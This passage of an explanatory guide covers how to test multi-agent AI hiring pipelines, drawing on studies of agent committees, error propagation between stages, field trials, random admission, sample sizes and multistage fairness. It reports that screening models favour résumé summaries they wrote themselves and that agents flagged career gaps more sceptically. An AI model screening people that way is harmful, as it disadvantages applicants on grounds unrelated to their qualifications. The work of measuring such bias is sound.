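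Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied hiring in *Beyond Outcome Gaps*. They took real, anonymised CVs and changed one detail at a time, such as the name, university or a career gap. Three agents, playing a technical lead, a developer and a recruiter, screened each candidate. Those who passed went to a second committee of three, playing an engineering vice-president, a hiring manager and a human-resources director. The agents in each committee judged the candidate separately, then debated if their votes differed. The experiment used GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and produced 311,494 records.

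Career gaps made little difference to who got hired, but GPT-5.4-mini agents flagged gap-related signs in their private assessments of 94% of candidates with a gap and 32% of those without. Part of that difference is expected, since a real gap gives an agent something to mention, but the agents also asked for more sceptical investigation of candidates with gaps. Similarly, candidates from top-tier universities scored 0.14–0.32 points higher than those from the lowest tier, while hire rates differed by only 1–2 percentage points.

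The hiring gaps may have been small partly because the committees were lenient. In a follow-up experiment, they hired 92.5% of candidates before any changes to the instructions. With a stricter employer, the same score differences could lead to a much larger hiring gap. The agents' notes are therefore better treated as an early warning than as proof of harm, especially since the experiment asked for private assessments and investigation requests that an ordinary pipeline might not produce.

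In the same follow-up, Zhao and colleagues instructed the agents to avoid the specific problems the team had found, such as treating a career gap as a risk without job-related evidence. These instructions cut a combined measure of unequal treatment by 72%, while the hire rate fell by only 1.9 percentage points. A general reminder to avoid bias didn't reduce the measure.

These experiments conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues mostly gave their agents little basis for choosing, so an earlier agent's reason could easily sway a later agent's choice. Wu and colleagues gave theirs school records and, in one arrangement, an independent prediction. In the hiring committees, unequal treatment appeared in notes and scores, but few of those differences affected the final vote. Amplification seems most likely when later agents have little independent evidence to weigh against the first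 opinion.

Real hiring probably includes both clear-cut and ambiguous cases. An applicant who lacks a required licence is an easy case whatever the previous agent wrote, but choosing between two similar finalists is more like the scenarios with no clear answer. An evaluator should report results for borderline applicants separately, because an average over the whole pool could hide an effect concentrated among them.

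### Whether later agents can recover from an error

A handoff can also contain a plain mistake. In *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) planted one in a pipeline that solved mathematical word problems. Its four stages extracted the facts, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. In the strict version, each stage after the first saw only the previous stage's output. The planted mistake was a false step and a wrong answer added to the first stage's output.

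Bu and colleagues then gave the original problem back to one, two or all three of the later stages. They use "re-derivability" to mean how much of the information a stage needs can be worked out again from the original material. The table shows accuracy on 120 problems.

| Model | Strict chain, no fault | Strict chain, fault | Problem restored to all later stages, no fault | Problem restored to all later stages, fault | One direct call, no chain |
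|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 21% | 87% | 60% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 20% | 81% | 58% | 82% |
| Phi-4 | 83% | 19% | 83% | 58% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 13% | 38% | 37% | 52% |

Restoring the problem recovered much of the lost accuracy for the first three models, but the fault still lowered their accuracy by 23–27 points. Llama did so badly in the strict chain that the fault had no detectable effect. Most of the benefit came from restoring the problem to the stage right after the fault. With Qwen3-14B, that alone raised accuracy under the fault from 37% of the fault-free level to 76% and added about 60 tokens to the original 918.

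The extra length of the prompt didn't explain the recovery. When Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the restored problem with a blank, Qwen3-14B kept only 22% of its fault-free accuracy. Even with the problem restored, showing the later stages everything the earlier ones had written made no detectable difference for three models and lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.5 points. That history also includes any mistake the first stage made.

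Adding an agent to inspect the work helped only if that agent could see the original problem. Accuracy was 36–61 points higher with an inspector that saw the problem than with one that didn't. With the two Qwen models, the inspector that couldn't see the problem changed no answers. In a pipeline with no fault, that inspector lowered accuracy by 19 points for Phi-4 and 13 for Llama. An employer that adds a reviewing agent but shows it only the shortlisting agent's notes could pay for a stage that does nothing or makes its screening less accurate.

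Unlike hiring decisions, these maths problems contain everything needed to find the one right answer. An agent with the résumé can similarly check dates, licences and years of experience. But it can't check "weak communicator" without the interview transcript, and even then it may have no clear standard for judging whether the first agent was right. Later agents are therefore likely to recover from factual errors more easily than from bad evaluations.

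In *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, Rahman (2026) tested what happens when evidence deteriorates. A single model, GLM-5.2, processed 60 cases based on complaints to a US consumer-finance regulator. One stage made a decision, another audited it and a third handled escalation. Each case came in four versions, with the evidence intact, compressed, partly missing or contradictory.

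Many pipelines try to catch failures by checking whether an agent's output has the required format. Here, that check would have made compressed evidence look better than intact evidence. At the decision stage, 51% of outputs had a valid format when the evidence was intact, compared with 85% when it was compressed, but the share that counted as successful fell from 51% to zero. The audit stage flagged damaged evidence in all 141 of its validly formatted outputs for degraded cases, but the escalation stage recovered none of its 112.

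The zeros look worse than they are because Rahman counted a stage as successful only if the model itself marked the case as valid, and no human checked those judgments. A model that correctly reported that the evidence was too poor to use would count as failing. The format rate on intact evidence was also low, which left a lot of room for improvement, so damaged evidence may not generally produce tidier output. Still, a model that can detect a problem may not be able to fix it, and a flag does little for an applicant unless the pipeline then retrieves the missing evidence or sends the case to someone who can.

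### When the screener wrote the résumé

The first handoff in a hiring pipeline is the applicant's résumé, which a language model may have written. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use and had several models rewrite only the opening summary of each. They then gave a model two summaries of the same person, one of them its own, and asked it to pick the stronger.

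The main commercial and open models were 67–82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summaries than human ones, after adjustments for length, style and similarity to the rest of the résumé. At 82 points, a model chooses its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The adjustments may not capture everything that makes a summary good, so Xu and colleagues also had 18 people compare pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them.

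Preferences between models were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over Llama 3.3's by 69 points and over GPT-4o's by 28, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 did not consistently favour their own over other models'. Using AI at all may therefore matter more than using the same AI as the employer, at least with some screening models.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the employer's model were 23–60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. If 10 in every 100 applicants with human-written résumés made the shortlist, about 12 to 16 in every 100 who used the model would. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. The impact ratio between the two groups would be 0.63 to 0.81. The four-fifths rule doesn't apply to writing tools, but a gap that size between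 groups of people would usually draw scrutiny.

The effect may be smaller in a real pipeline. The models compared only the summaries, whereas a real screener also reads about jobs, skills and education. The models also had to choose between two descriptions of the same person, so only the writing differed. Still, the result is measured evidence of the problem that human-resources professionals reported in the BambooHR survey, and a per-stage audit by race or sex wouldn't test for it.

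Self-preference could also affect handoffs between agents, although Xu and colleagues didn't test that. If the same model summarises every applicant and ranks the summaries, its self-preference gives no applicant an advantage. Self-preference could matter if some applicants have an AI summary and others have a recruiter's notes, as might happen with employee referrals.

Telling the model to ignore who wrote a résumé, or combining its vote with votes from smaller models, reduced its preference for its own writing over human writing by 17–63%. If the original gap were 82 points, a 63% reduction would still leave a gap of about 30 points.

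### A procedure for testing handoffs

The iterated audit changes an applicant's group and follows the effect. The same logged pipeline can test any other part of a handoff:

1. **Record every handoff.** Keep the same log as for the iterated audit, and add any notes that an agent kept to itself.
2. **Measure the noise.** Rerun the later stages several times on unchanged handoffs and count how many final decisions change. Rerun the agent that writes the handoff as well, since its summaries may vary more than the decisions do.
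3. **Change one thing at a time.** Raise or lower a score, remove the evaluative sentence from a summary, swap in a summary from another run, or plant a factual error.
4. **Blank the handoff.** Try both a short neutral line and neutral text as long as the original. The choice can matter. With Qwen3-14B, Bu and colleagues found no clear difference between the faulty message and a short neutral line, but filler of the same length as the message lowered accuracy by 19 points.
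5. **Restore the original file.** Give it to the next agent alongside the handoff, and then on its own.
6. **Rerun every later stage.** A changed score may not affect the final decision, and a small change may grow before the end.
7. **Compare final decisions person by person.** Count changes in each direction, separately for qualified and unqualified applicants where the answer is known, and for borderline cases.

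To test the applicant's handoff to the pipeline, the evaluator can have several models, including the one that does the screening, rewrite a sample of human-written résumés. The facts must stay the same in every version.

Suppose an evaluator has résumés from 100 qualified nurses and deletes the nursing licence from each summary before the shortlisting agent reads it. The number advanced to the final list might look like this:

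| What the shortlisting agent reads | Nurses advanced |
|---|---|
| Correct summary | 90 |
| Summary without the licence | 35 |
| Summary without the licence, plus the original résumé | 70 |
| Original résumé only | 88 |

If reruns with the correct summary typically change about four decisions, the difference between 90 and 88 means little. When the summary omits the licence, 55 nurses lose their place, and restoring the résumé brings back 35 of them. Most of the other 20 remain excluded because the agent follows the summary even though the résumé shows the licence.

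## Running the whole pipeline as a test

Changing a handoff shows how one agent's mistake affects the next agent. To find out who gets through the whole chain, an evaluator has to send applicants through every stage and follow each one to the end. There are three main ways to do this.

| Test | What it can show | What it can't show | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed applicants sent through every stage | How many people known to be qualified or unqualified the chain selects | Whether real applicants would fare the same way | Writing realistic applicants |
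| Repeated runs on the same applicants | How much of the result is chance, and whether two versions of a pipeline choose the same people | Whether the choices are right | More model calls, or a second set of human reviewers |
| Trials with real applicants | Effects on offers, retention and job performance | How people whom every version rejects would have done | Large numbers of applicants, and months of waiting |

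### Constructed applicants

Nobody knows how most rejected applicants would have performed, but an evaluator who creates test résumés can decide in advance which candidates are qualified. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) uses pairs of résumés built for particular jobs so that either one candidate is known to be better or both are equally qualified. Many models didn't consistently pick the better candidate or reliably decline to choose between equal ones. In a multi-stage pipeline, an arbitrary choice between equal candidates becomes a final rejection for one of them.

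In the running example, the three audit reports couldn't show whether the chain would keep 146 or 180 of the 200 qualified people. Suppose the evaluator sends 200 constructed qualified applicants through all three agents and 146 pass. That is a pass rate of 73%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 79%, which rules out the 90% that would pass if the agents made identical errors. A fairly small test can therefore answer the question, as long as the constructed applicants resemble real ones.

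That condition is harder to meet for a chain than for a single agent, because each applicant needs a résumé, assessment answers and interview responses that fit together. If the evaluator makes every qualified applicant strong on all three, the chain will look better than it is, since many capable people have a weak résumé or interview badly. The mix of strengths and weaknesses should come from real applicants where possible. It also helps to have several people or models write the material, because a screening model may score its own prose higher.

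The test should also include several versions of the same applicant. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) varied the wording, structure and polish of resumes while keeping the evidence of competence the same. Llama-3.1-8B was the best of the models tested at identifying stronger candidates, but these changes reversed 29.6% of its decisions between pairs of candidates, and 41.4% of Mistral-7B's. Both are small, old models, so the percentages probably overstate the problem in current systems.

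In *When AI Should Not Decide*, Alsayed (2026) did something similar for interviews, using 540 synthetic answers. Some showed the required skill, some described bad practice and some gave too little information to judge, and each came in three wordings. In the final test of 216 answers, one rule sent a case for further assessment if rewording changed the decision. The rule held back 11 decisions, ten of which had matched the reference labels, so holding back unstable decisions can delay many correct ones. However, the reference labels were produced with AI assistance and no independent human check, so the test measured agreement with those labels, not whether the decisions were right.

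### Running the same applicants again

A chain that keeps 73% of qualified applicants might keep the same people every time, or it might give each of them a 73% chance. Telling these apart requires a second run on the same applicants. If the chain keeps the same people, all 146 who passed the first run will pass again, but if each has a 73% chance, only about 107 will.

In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang used repeated runs to compare two ways of screening. They took 200 job postings and constructed a strong, a borderline and a weak résumé for each, which gave 600 pairs. They ran both procedures with GPT-5.5 and with Claude Opus 4.7:

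- **One call.** The model reads the résumé and the posting together, then scores the match from the employer's side and from the candidate's. The application passes if the average is at least 0.75.
- **Two agents.** One agent sees only the résumé and the other sees only the posting. They exchange messages for up to 12 rounds, and a high score from one side can't make up for a low score from the other. A preliminary check rejects résumés that list fewer than 10% of the required skills.

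Gao and Jiang propose three measures. The first is volume, or how many applications advance. Switching from one call to two agents raised it from 33.3% to 39.3% with GPT-5.5 and from 34.0% to 35.5% with Opus 4.7. With Opus, the two-agent procedure added 24 applications and removed 15, so 39 of the 600 decisions changed even though the net gain was only nine.

The second measure is membership, or which applications advance. To compare lists of similar length, Gao and Jiang lowered the one-call pass mark until about as many borderline applications passed as with the two agents. They then calculated the overlap by dividing the number of applications on both lists by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 50 that share 25 names have an overlap of 25/75, or 0.33.

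| Borderline applications, similar pass volumes | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One call, compared with its own reruns | 0.74–0.87 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Two agents, compared with their own reruns | 0.66–0.71 | 0.57–0.75 |
| One call compared with two agents | 0.35–0.43 | 0.35–0.41 |

If two lists are equally long, an overlap of 0.35 to 0.43 means they share 52–60% of their names. Reruns of the same procedure had overlaps of 0.57 to 0.87, which means they shared 73–93%. Replacing the procedure therefore changed who advanced far more than rerunning it did, even with the same model and the same number of passes. No pass mark for the one-call average reproduced the list that the two agents consistently chose.

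The third measure is recurrence, or whether the same applications advance again. Gao and Jiang took applications that had passed three runs in a row and ran them three more times. With two agents, 45 of 56 passed all three new runs, and with one call, 60 of 71 did. Most of the applications that did not pass again with two agents were ones that only the two-agent procedure had consistently passed. Of these, 11 of 20 passed the new runs, compared with 34 of the 36 that both procedures had consistently passed. The difference was clear for GPT-5.5 and uncertain for Opus 4.7, and one-call screening showed no similar drop.

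The study can't show which procedure is better, because it has no data on interviews, hires or job performance to compare them against. It also includes no demographic analysis. GPT-5.5 wrote the résumés it later screened, and the two procedures differ in so many ways that the results can't be attributed to the conversation between agents alone. But the three measures take little work to calculate, and an employer could use them whenever it replaces a model or adds an agent.

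### Two committees judging the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS ran this kind of test on human reviewers by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) revisits the first experiment, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second.

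| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Accepted by both committees | 22 | 99 |
| Accepted by only one | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Accepted by neither | 101 | 580 |
| Average share of a committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

The two committees disagreed on 23% of papers in 2021, but most of their agreement was on papers that both rejected. The agreement also includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. About half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, that share would have been about 77%, so the reviewers did only moderately better than chance.

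On Gao and Jiang's measure, the committees' lists overlapped by about 0.33 in both years. Two groups of people following the same procedure agreed with each other about as little as the one-call and two-agent procedures did. The comparison is rough because Gao and Jiang's figures cover only borderline applications, but it suggests that employers shouldn't assume human screening is a stable standard to measure agents against.

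Being more selective would have made the results more arbitrary. If the 2021 conference had accepted only the papers chosen for talks or special mention, the two committees would have picked 29 and 25 papers and agreed on three. Many hiring pipelines select a smaller share of applicants than that conference accepted, and their last stages compare people who are already similar.

However, lists can agree and still be wrong. An agent that rejects everyone with a career break will do so every time, and its lists will overlap perfectly. Rerunning the same model reveals only its random variation, while a second committee also brings different opinions. The closest equivalent for a chain of agents is a second chain built from different models, though even different models tend to share some errors.

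NeurIPS's rule for disagreements is worth copying. It accepted a paper if either committee did, unless someone found a fatal flaw. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that this added 92 papers to the 2021 conference, so the test gave authors a second chance at acceptance and didn't take places from them. The committees didn't know which papers were duplicates, so they couldn't judge those papers differently.

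### Trials that follow real applicants

The largest field trial of an AI hiring stage is Jabarian and Henkel's study of voice interviews. At a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines, the study randomly assigned applicants who passed an initial screen to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between the two. Applicants then took a language and analytical test, and human recruiters decided whom to hire. Zhao and Wei report that the main comparison in the study's 2026 revision covered 53,660 applications.

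With the AI interviewer, 9.73% of applicants received an offer, compared with 8.70% with a human interviewer. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. Much of this difference came from the extra offers. Among people who had accepted an offer, the AI group was 6% more likely to start and to stay for at least a month. This comparison is less reliable than the others because recruiters, rather than random assignment, decided who got that far.

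The extra offers don't by themselves show that the AI found better people. Recruiters reviewed their own interviews in one group and the AI's in the other, so they may have been more generous when they hadn't conducted the interview. They gave AI-interviewed applicants fewer low scores and more medium ones, with no change in high scores. The retention figures are some evidence that they weren't simply lowering their standards. Jabarian and Henkel also report in their 2026 abstract that the hires were no less productive, but Zhao and Wei point out that only some of the hires had performance records.

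The trial also recorded why the AI stage lost applicants. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. Of the applicants who could choose their type of interviewer, 78% picked the AI, and they had lower test scores on average than those who didn't. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up that uses this group to study whether stronger applicants prefer one type of interviewer.

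In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) put an AI interview before the human one. In their larger experiment, they randomly assigned 34,493 applicants for a junior software job to two groups. In one group, recruiters chose 35 finalists from résumés and an automated résumé score. In the other, applicants were first invited to a 30–40 minute AI interview, and recruiters chose 35 finalists using the interview reports as well. A hiring manager then interviewed the finalists without knowing which group they came from.

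The manager passed 54% of the finalists from the AI group (19 people) and 34% of the others (12 people). The standard error of that 20-point difference is 11.8 points. Reshuffling the group labels produced a difference at least as large about 15% of the time, so the result could easily be chance. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics raised the estimate to 26 points and made it statistically significant, but it is still based on 70 people.

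Part of the difference may also come from pool size. The AI group had 25,536 applicants and the other had 8,957, and the best 35 of a larger pool should be better even if the interview adds nothing. Aka and colleagues simulated this and found that pool size could account for 4.5 points or none, depending on how they modelled applicant quality.

Their other experiment avoids the problem by giving both groups of recruiters similar pools. All 1,108 candidates had completed the AI interview, but only some recruiters saw the reports. Of the finalists chosen with the reports, 46% passed the manager's interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without them, a difference of 17.5 percentage points (standard error 8.5). Each recruiter worked in only one group, so some of the difference could come from the recruiters rather than the reports. Two of the four researchers also have positions at the company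 that makes the interview tool.

Only a quarter of the applicants invited to the AI interview completed it. Recruiters could still have chosen the others but didn't, so a step that looked optional in effect screened out three-quarters of the pool. An evaluator has to include these people, because comparing only those who finish the interview with everyone in the other group would mix the effect of the interview with the effect of motivation. Five months later, 21% of those who completed the interview but failed it reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who never completed it.

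*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss directly in a trial that began in 2024. The trial advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to confirm their interest, 85% continued, compared with 40% of those who had to record answers to interview questions. With a live video interview, 68% continued, although that group had only 94 people. Recorded interviews also deterred strong applicants. Among those with the top 10% of résumé scores, 92% continued when no interview was required, but only 44% did when they had to record one. Men and women were equally likely to continue without an interview, but women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded one.

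Avery and colleagues rejected nobody for a low résumé score, and they had both an AI tool and professional recruiters score the completed interviews. This avoids much of the range restriction that usually distorts such comparisons. A year later, the AI scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had found a new job, moved into work or reached a senior position. But these outcomes don't measure how well people do their jobs. The AI tool comes from a platform that many large employers use, so its scores might partly predict which applicants would pass similar tools elsewhere.

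| Trial | Latest outcome measured | What it leaves unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Henkel | One-month retention, and productivity for some hires | People rejected by the initial screen, and long-term performance |
| Aka and colleagues | Passing the final interview, and new jobs reported on LinkedIn | Performance or retention after hiring |
| Avery and colleagues | Jobs reported on LinkedIn a year later | Performance in any job |

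None of these trials let an AI agent reject applicants on its own, and none tested several agents in a row, so they provide little evidence about a chain like the one in the running example.

### Random admission

Even a large trial misses people whom every version of the pipeline rejects. Random admission reaches them by advancing a small random share of rejected applicants and seeing how they do. It works like this:

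1. **Choose the rejections to test.** Leave out people who can't legally do the job, such as nurses without a licence.
2. **Set each person's chance of admission.** It can be higher near the pass mark, where mistakes are likely to be common, but everyone included needs some chance. Group membership shouldn't affect it.
3. **Draw the names by computer and record the chances.** A recruiter who picks "promising" rejects brings back the unrecorded judgments that the draw is meant to remove.
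4. **Hide the draw from later stages.** An interviewer who knows that an applicant was rejected earlier may mark them down.
5. **Get an outcome for everyone drawn.** If the next agent rejects them in the usual way, the employer learns only that two agents agree. To find out whether they were qualified, it has to hire them, give them a paid work trial or assess them thoroughly in some other way.
6. **Weight the results.** Each person counts as 1 divided by their chance of admission.

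Suppose an agent rejects 10,000 people, 1,000 of them just below the pass mark and 9,000 far below it. The employer admits 20% of those just below the mark and 2% of the rest.

| | Rejected | Chance of admission | Admitted | Found to be qualified | Weight | Estimated qualified people among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the pass mark | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 30 | 5 | 150 |
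| Far below it | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | 2 | 50 | 100 |

The agent therefore rejected about 250 qualified people, or 2.5%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 8.4% (32 of 380), which is too high because the sample included disproportionately many people near the pass mark. The estimate for the lower group is imprecise, since one more qualified person in that group's sample would add 50 to the total.

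The arithmetic is the same as for weighting past hires, but here the employer set the chances itself, so it doesn't have to estimate them or assume that nothing unrecorded affected them.

The main drawback is the time spent assessing people who mostly turn out to be unqualified. In the running example, the first agent rejects 580 people, of whom 20 are qualified. Admitting 5% of the 580 means assessing 29 people to find, on average, one who is qualified. An AI interview costs little, but a work trial doesn't, and a bad hire can harm customers and colleagues.

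The ethical case for a random draw is strongest when the employer adds places for the test, as NeurIPS did, so that nobody loses a place because of it. Applicants should also know about the draw. In child protection, the equivalent test would be to investigate a random share of the calls that screeners had dismissed. This could find children at risk, but most of the families drawn would face an investigation that nobody thought was justified, so the test would need a much stronger reason than a better estimate.

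An employer can also aim its exploration at the applicants it knows least about. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) used records from a Fortune 500 company to compare two algorithms for choosing whom to interview. One picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus to that chance when the prediction was more uncertain. If two applicants each had a predicted chance of 20%, but the plausible range was 18–22% for one and 5–35% for the other, this algorithm would choose the applicant with the wider range. Both algorithms learned from the results as they went.

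| Who chose the interviewees | Estimated share hired | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Algorithm without the bonus | 32% | 4.2% |
| Algorithm with the bonus | 27% | 24.3% |

The bonus lowered the share hired by about five percentage points, but that share was still far above the recruiters' 10%. With the bonus, the algorithm also selected many more applicants for interviews from groups with few past hires to learn from, even though diversity was not one of its goals. In a simulation where applicants' prospects changed over time, Li and colleagues found that exploring algorithms learned about these changes more effectively.

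These results come from past records, not from a live trial. The company knew the outcome only for applicants it had interviewed, so Li and colleagues weighted those applicants to represent the rest. A further check, using the random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient screeners, also favoured the algorithms. "Hired" here means that someone received and accepted an offer. Performance ratings, which existed for only a small subset of workers, favoured the algorithms too.

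The uncertainty bonus is better for improving a screen than for auditing it. It directs interviews to the applicants the company can learn most from, but it gives no chance to applicants the algorithm wrongly rejects with high confidence. Random admission wastes more interviews, but it can find those applicants.

### How many applicants a trial needs

To compare two rates, an evaluator can estimate the number of people needed in each group as:

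n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The groups might be men and women in one pipeline, or applicants assigned to two versions of it.

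In each row of this table, the impact ratio is 0.8:

| Rates compared | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 385 |
| 20% and 16% | about 1,440 |
| 10% and 8% | about 3,200 |
| 2% and 1.6% | about 17,300 |

Detecting a relative gap among the final hires therefore takes about 45 times as many applicants as detecting the same gap at a stage that passes half of them. This helps explain why audits of single stages are so common, and why finding no significant gap among hires often tells an employer very little about whether one exists.

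A trial's ability to detect a difference depends on how many people have the outcome being compared, however many applied. The voice-interview trial was large enough to detect the difference it found. Detecting a difference between 8.70% and 9.73% takes about 12,400 people in each group, and the two groups together had more than twice that total. Aka and colleagues also had tens of thousands of applicants, but the outcome existed only for the 70 finalists. With 35 finalists in each group, a trial can reliably detect only a gap of about 32 percentage points or more. Detecting their 20-point difference would have taken about 93 finalists in each group.

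### When a pipeline is too small

Most employers will never have 17,300 applicants in each group. They can collect data for longer, or ask the vendor to analyse several clients together, as long as groups are compared within each job. If the agents change during data collection, the combined figures will mix results from different pipelines, so the evaluator should record which version judged each person. The evaluator should also fix the end date in advance, because stopping as soon as a difference becomes significant produces many false alarms.

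A test needs fewer people if it measures an earlier outcome. Comparing who reaches the interview, for example, takes far fewer people than comparing who gets hired, but it will miss any gap that arises later.

Tests on paired applications are often the best option. Suppose a pipeline passes 52% of applications under men's names and 48% under women's. Detecting this gap by comparing separate groups of men and women would take about 2,450 people in each group. Now suppose the evaluator runs each application under both names, and the result changes in the men's favour for 7% of applications and in the women's favour for 3%. About 490 applications are then enough, because pairing removes differences between applicants that have nothing to do with the names. An employer can compare an old pipeline with a new one in the same way, by running both on its stored applications.

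Testing the whole pipeline requires being able to run it again. In Barcelona, Galdón-Clavell found that analysts did not adequately record their search terms or their reasons for shortlisting people, so nobody could rerun the search or the shortlisting. An employer without these records has to start keeping them before it can test much of the pipeline.

A small sample can also make wrongful rejections look rarer than they are. If an employer randomly admits 60 rejected applicants and none turns out to be qualified, the true share of qualified applicants among those rejected could be as high as about 5% (roughly 3 divided by the number tested). In the running example, 5% of the first agent's 580 rejections would be 29 people, more than the 20 qualified applicants it actually rejects. The employer should report that upper limit alongside the zero.

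## Deciding which part of the pipeline to change

An employer can find a real problem and still change the wrong part of the pipeline. The Equality Action Center (2025), a US group that works with employers on bias, describes a company where white men's share rose by 28 percentage points between application and offer, to 70%. The share of men of colour fell by 28 points, to 11%. The company recruited from more networks, which raised men of colour's share of applicants by 8 points but did little about the losses that followed. If the new applicants displaced white men and each group's chance of an offer stayed the same, men of colour would go from 11% of offers to only about 15%. (The Center blames bias among hiring managers, though these figures alone can't show the cause.)

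### Constraining every stage or only the final result

An employer can require equal pass rates between groups at every stage, or only in the final selection. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, call these local and global fairness. Exactly equal rates at every stage guarantee equal final rates. The reverse isn't true, because one stage can offset another, so the global rule leaves the employer more freedom. The price of local fairness measures what that freedom is worth:

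price of local fairness = best precision under the global rule / best precision under the local rule

Suppose an employer can interview 100 people and hire 30. Precision is then the number of qualified hires divided by 30. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 20 are qualified. Résumés show exactly who is qualified in group A but give no useful information about who is qualified in group B. Interviews show exactly who is qualified in either group.

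| Rule | Interviewed from A | Interviewed from B | Qualified people found | Qualified among 30 hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hires only | 20 | 80 | 20 from A, 16 from B | 30 |
| Equal interviews and equal hires | 50 | 50 | 20 from A, 10 from B | 25 |

The ratio here is 30/25, or 1.2, and it exceeds 1 only because interviews are scarce. An employer that could interview all 200 people would hire 30 qualified ones under either rule. Cheap AI interviews should therefore reduce the number of qualified hires lost to stage-level fairness.

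Emelianov and colleagues calculated the price on three public datasets about income, criminal risk and credit. They kept six yes-or-no features from each, split them artificially between two stages, and selected 30% of people at the end. The price reached 1.6 in the worst cases, which means that the local rule's precision was 37.5% lower than the global rule's, not 60% lower as the paper says. The global rule's drawback was unequal first-stage pass rates, which in some cases differed by about 60 percentage points between the two groups even though the final rates were equal.

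Both figures depended on when the algorithm was given each person's group. If it had this information from the start, local fairness usually reduced precision only a little, but the global rule, which applies only to the final result, led to very different treatment of the groups at the first stage. If it got the information only at the second stage, local fairness reduced precision more, while the global rule came closer to equal treatment throughout. Most combinations of features therefore allowed a selection that was both reasonably precise and roughly fair at each stage, though a few did not. The calculation assumes that the employer knows exactly how likely each kind of applicant is to be qualified, which few employers do.

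Precision isn't the only consideration, because biases that cancel out in the final numbers can still harm individual applicants. Suppose 100 qualified women and 100 qualified men apply. The résumé agent passes 60 of the women and all the men, and the interview agent then passes all 60 women and 60 of the men. The final numbers are equal, but 40 qualified women never got an interview, and favoring the other women at the interview stage doesn't help them. The majority in *Connecticut v. Teal* reasoned in much the same way. Also, if the employer later replaces the résumé agent with an unbiased one, the interview agent's bias against men will create a new gap. It seems better to correct each stage where possible and use the final result as a check.

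Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022), in *Multi Stage Screening*, consider an employer that can't replace its tests and can change only who advances after each one. In their example, a test passes every qualified person in group A but only 80% of those in group B, and it passes half the unqualified people in both. With 100 qualified and 100 unqualified applicants in each group, two of the possible corrections work out like this:

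- **Advance 80% of the people in A who pass, chosen at random, and everyone in B who passes.** This sends 160 qualified and 90 unqualified people to the final interview, so 64% of interviewees are qualified.
- **Advance everyone in A who passes, and everyone in B whatever their result.** This sends 200 qualified and 150 unqualified people, so 57% are qualified.

Both options give qualified people in the two groups the same chance of an interview. But the more precise correction does so by rejecting 20 qualified people from A to match the 20 the test screens out from B, which is hard to defend to the 20 from A.

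Blum and colleagues proved that an employer that cares only about precision can always achieve the highest possible precision while treating qualified people equally at every stage. This is consistent with the losses that Emelianov and colleagues found, because Blum's model assumes unlimited interviews and plenty of applicants. If the employer also cares how many qualified people it loses, the best way to use one test can depend on all the others, so tuning stages separately may miss the best policy. The proofs also assume that a test result depends only on a person's group and true qualification, which rules out the shared errors that language models tend to make.

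These corrections use group membership, and US law generally forbids employers to set different cutoff scores by race or sex. If the policy must ignore group membership, the only fair option in the model is sometimes to bypass every test. *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness* (Cohen, Lipton and Mansour, 2019) finds that if tests are noisier for one group, an employer can't give everyone the same number of tests, apply the same rule and get the same outcomes for both groups. The employer could respond by offering another test to anyone whose result is uncertain, whatever their group.

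### Why a fairer shortlist may not change who is hired

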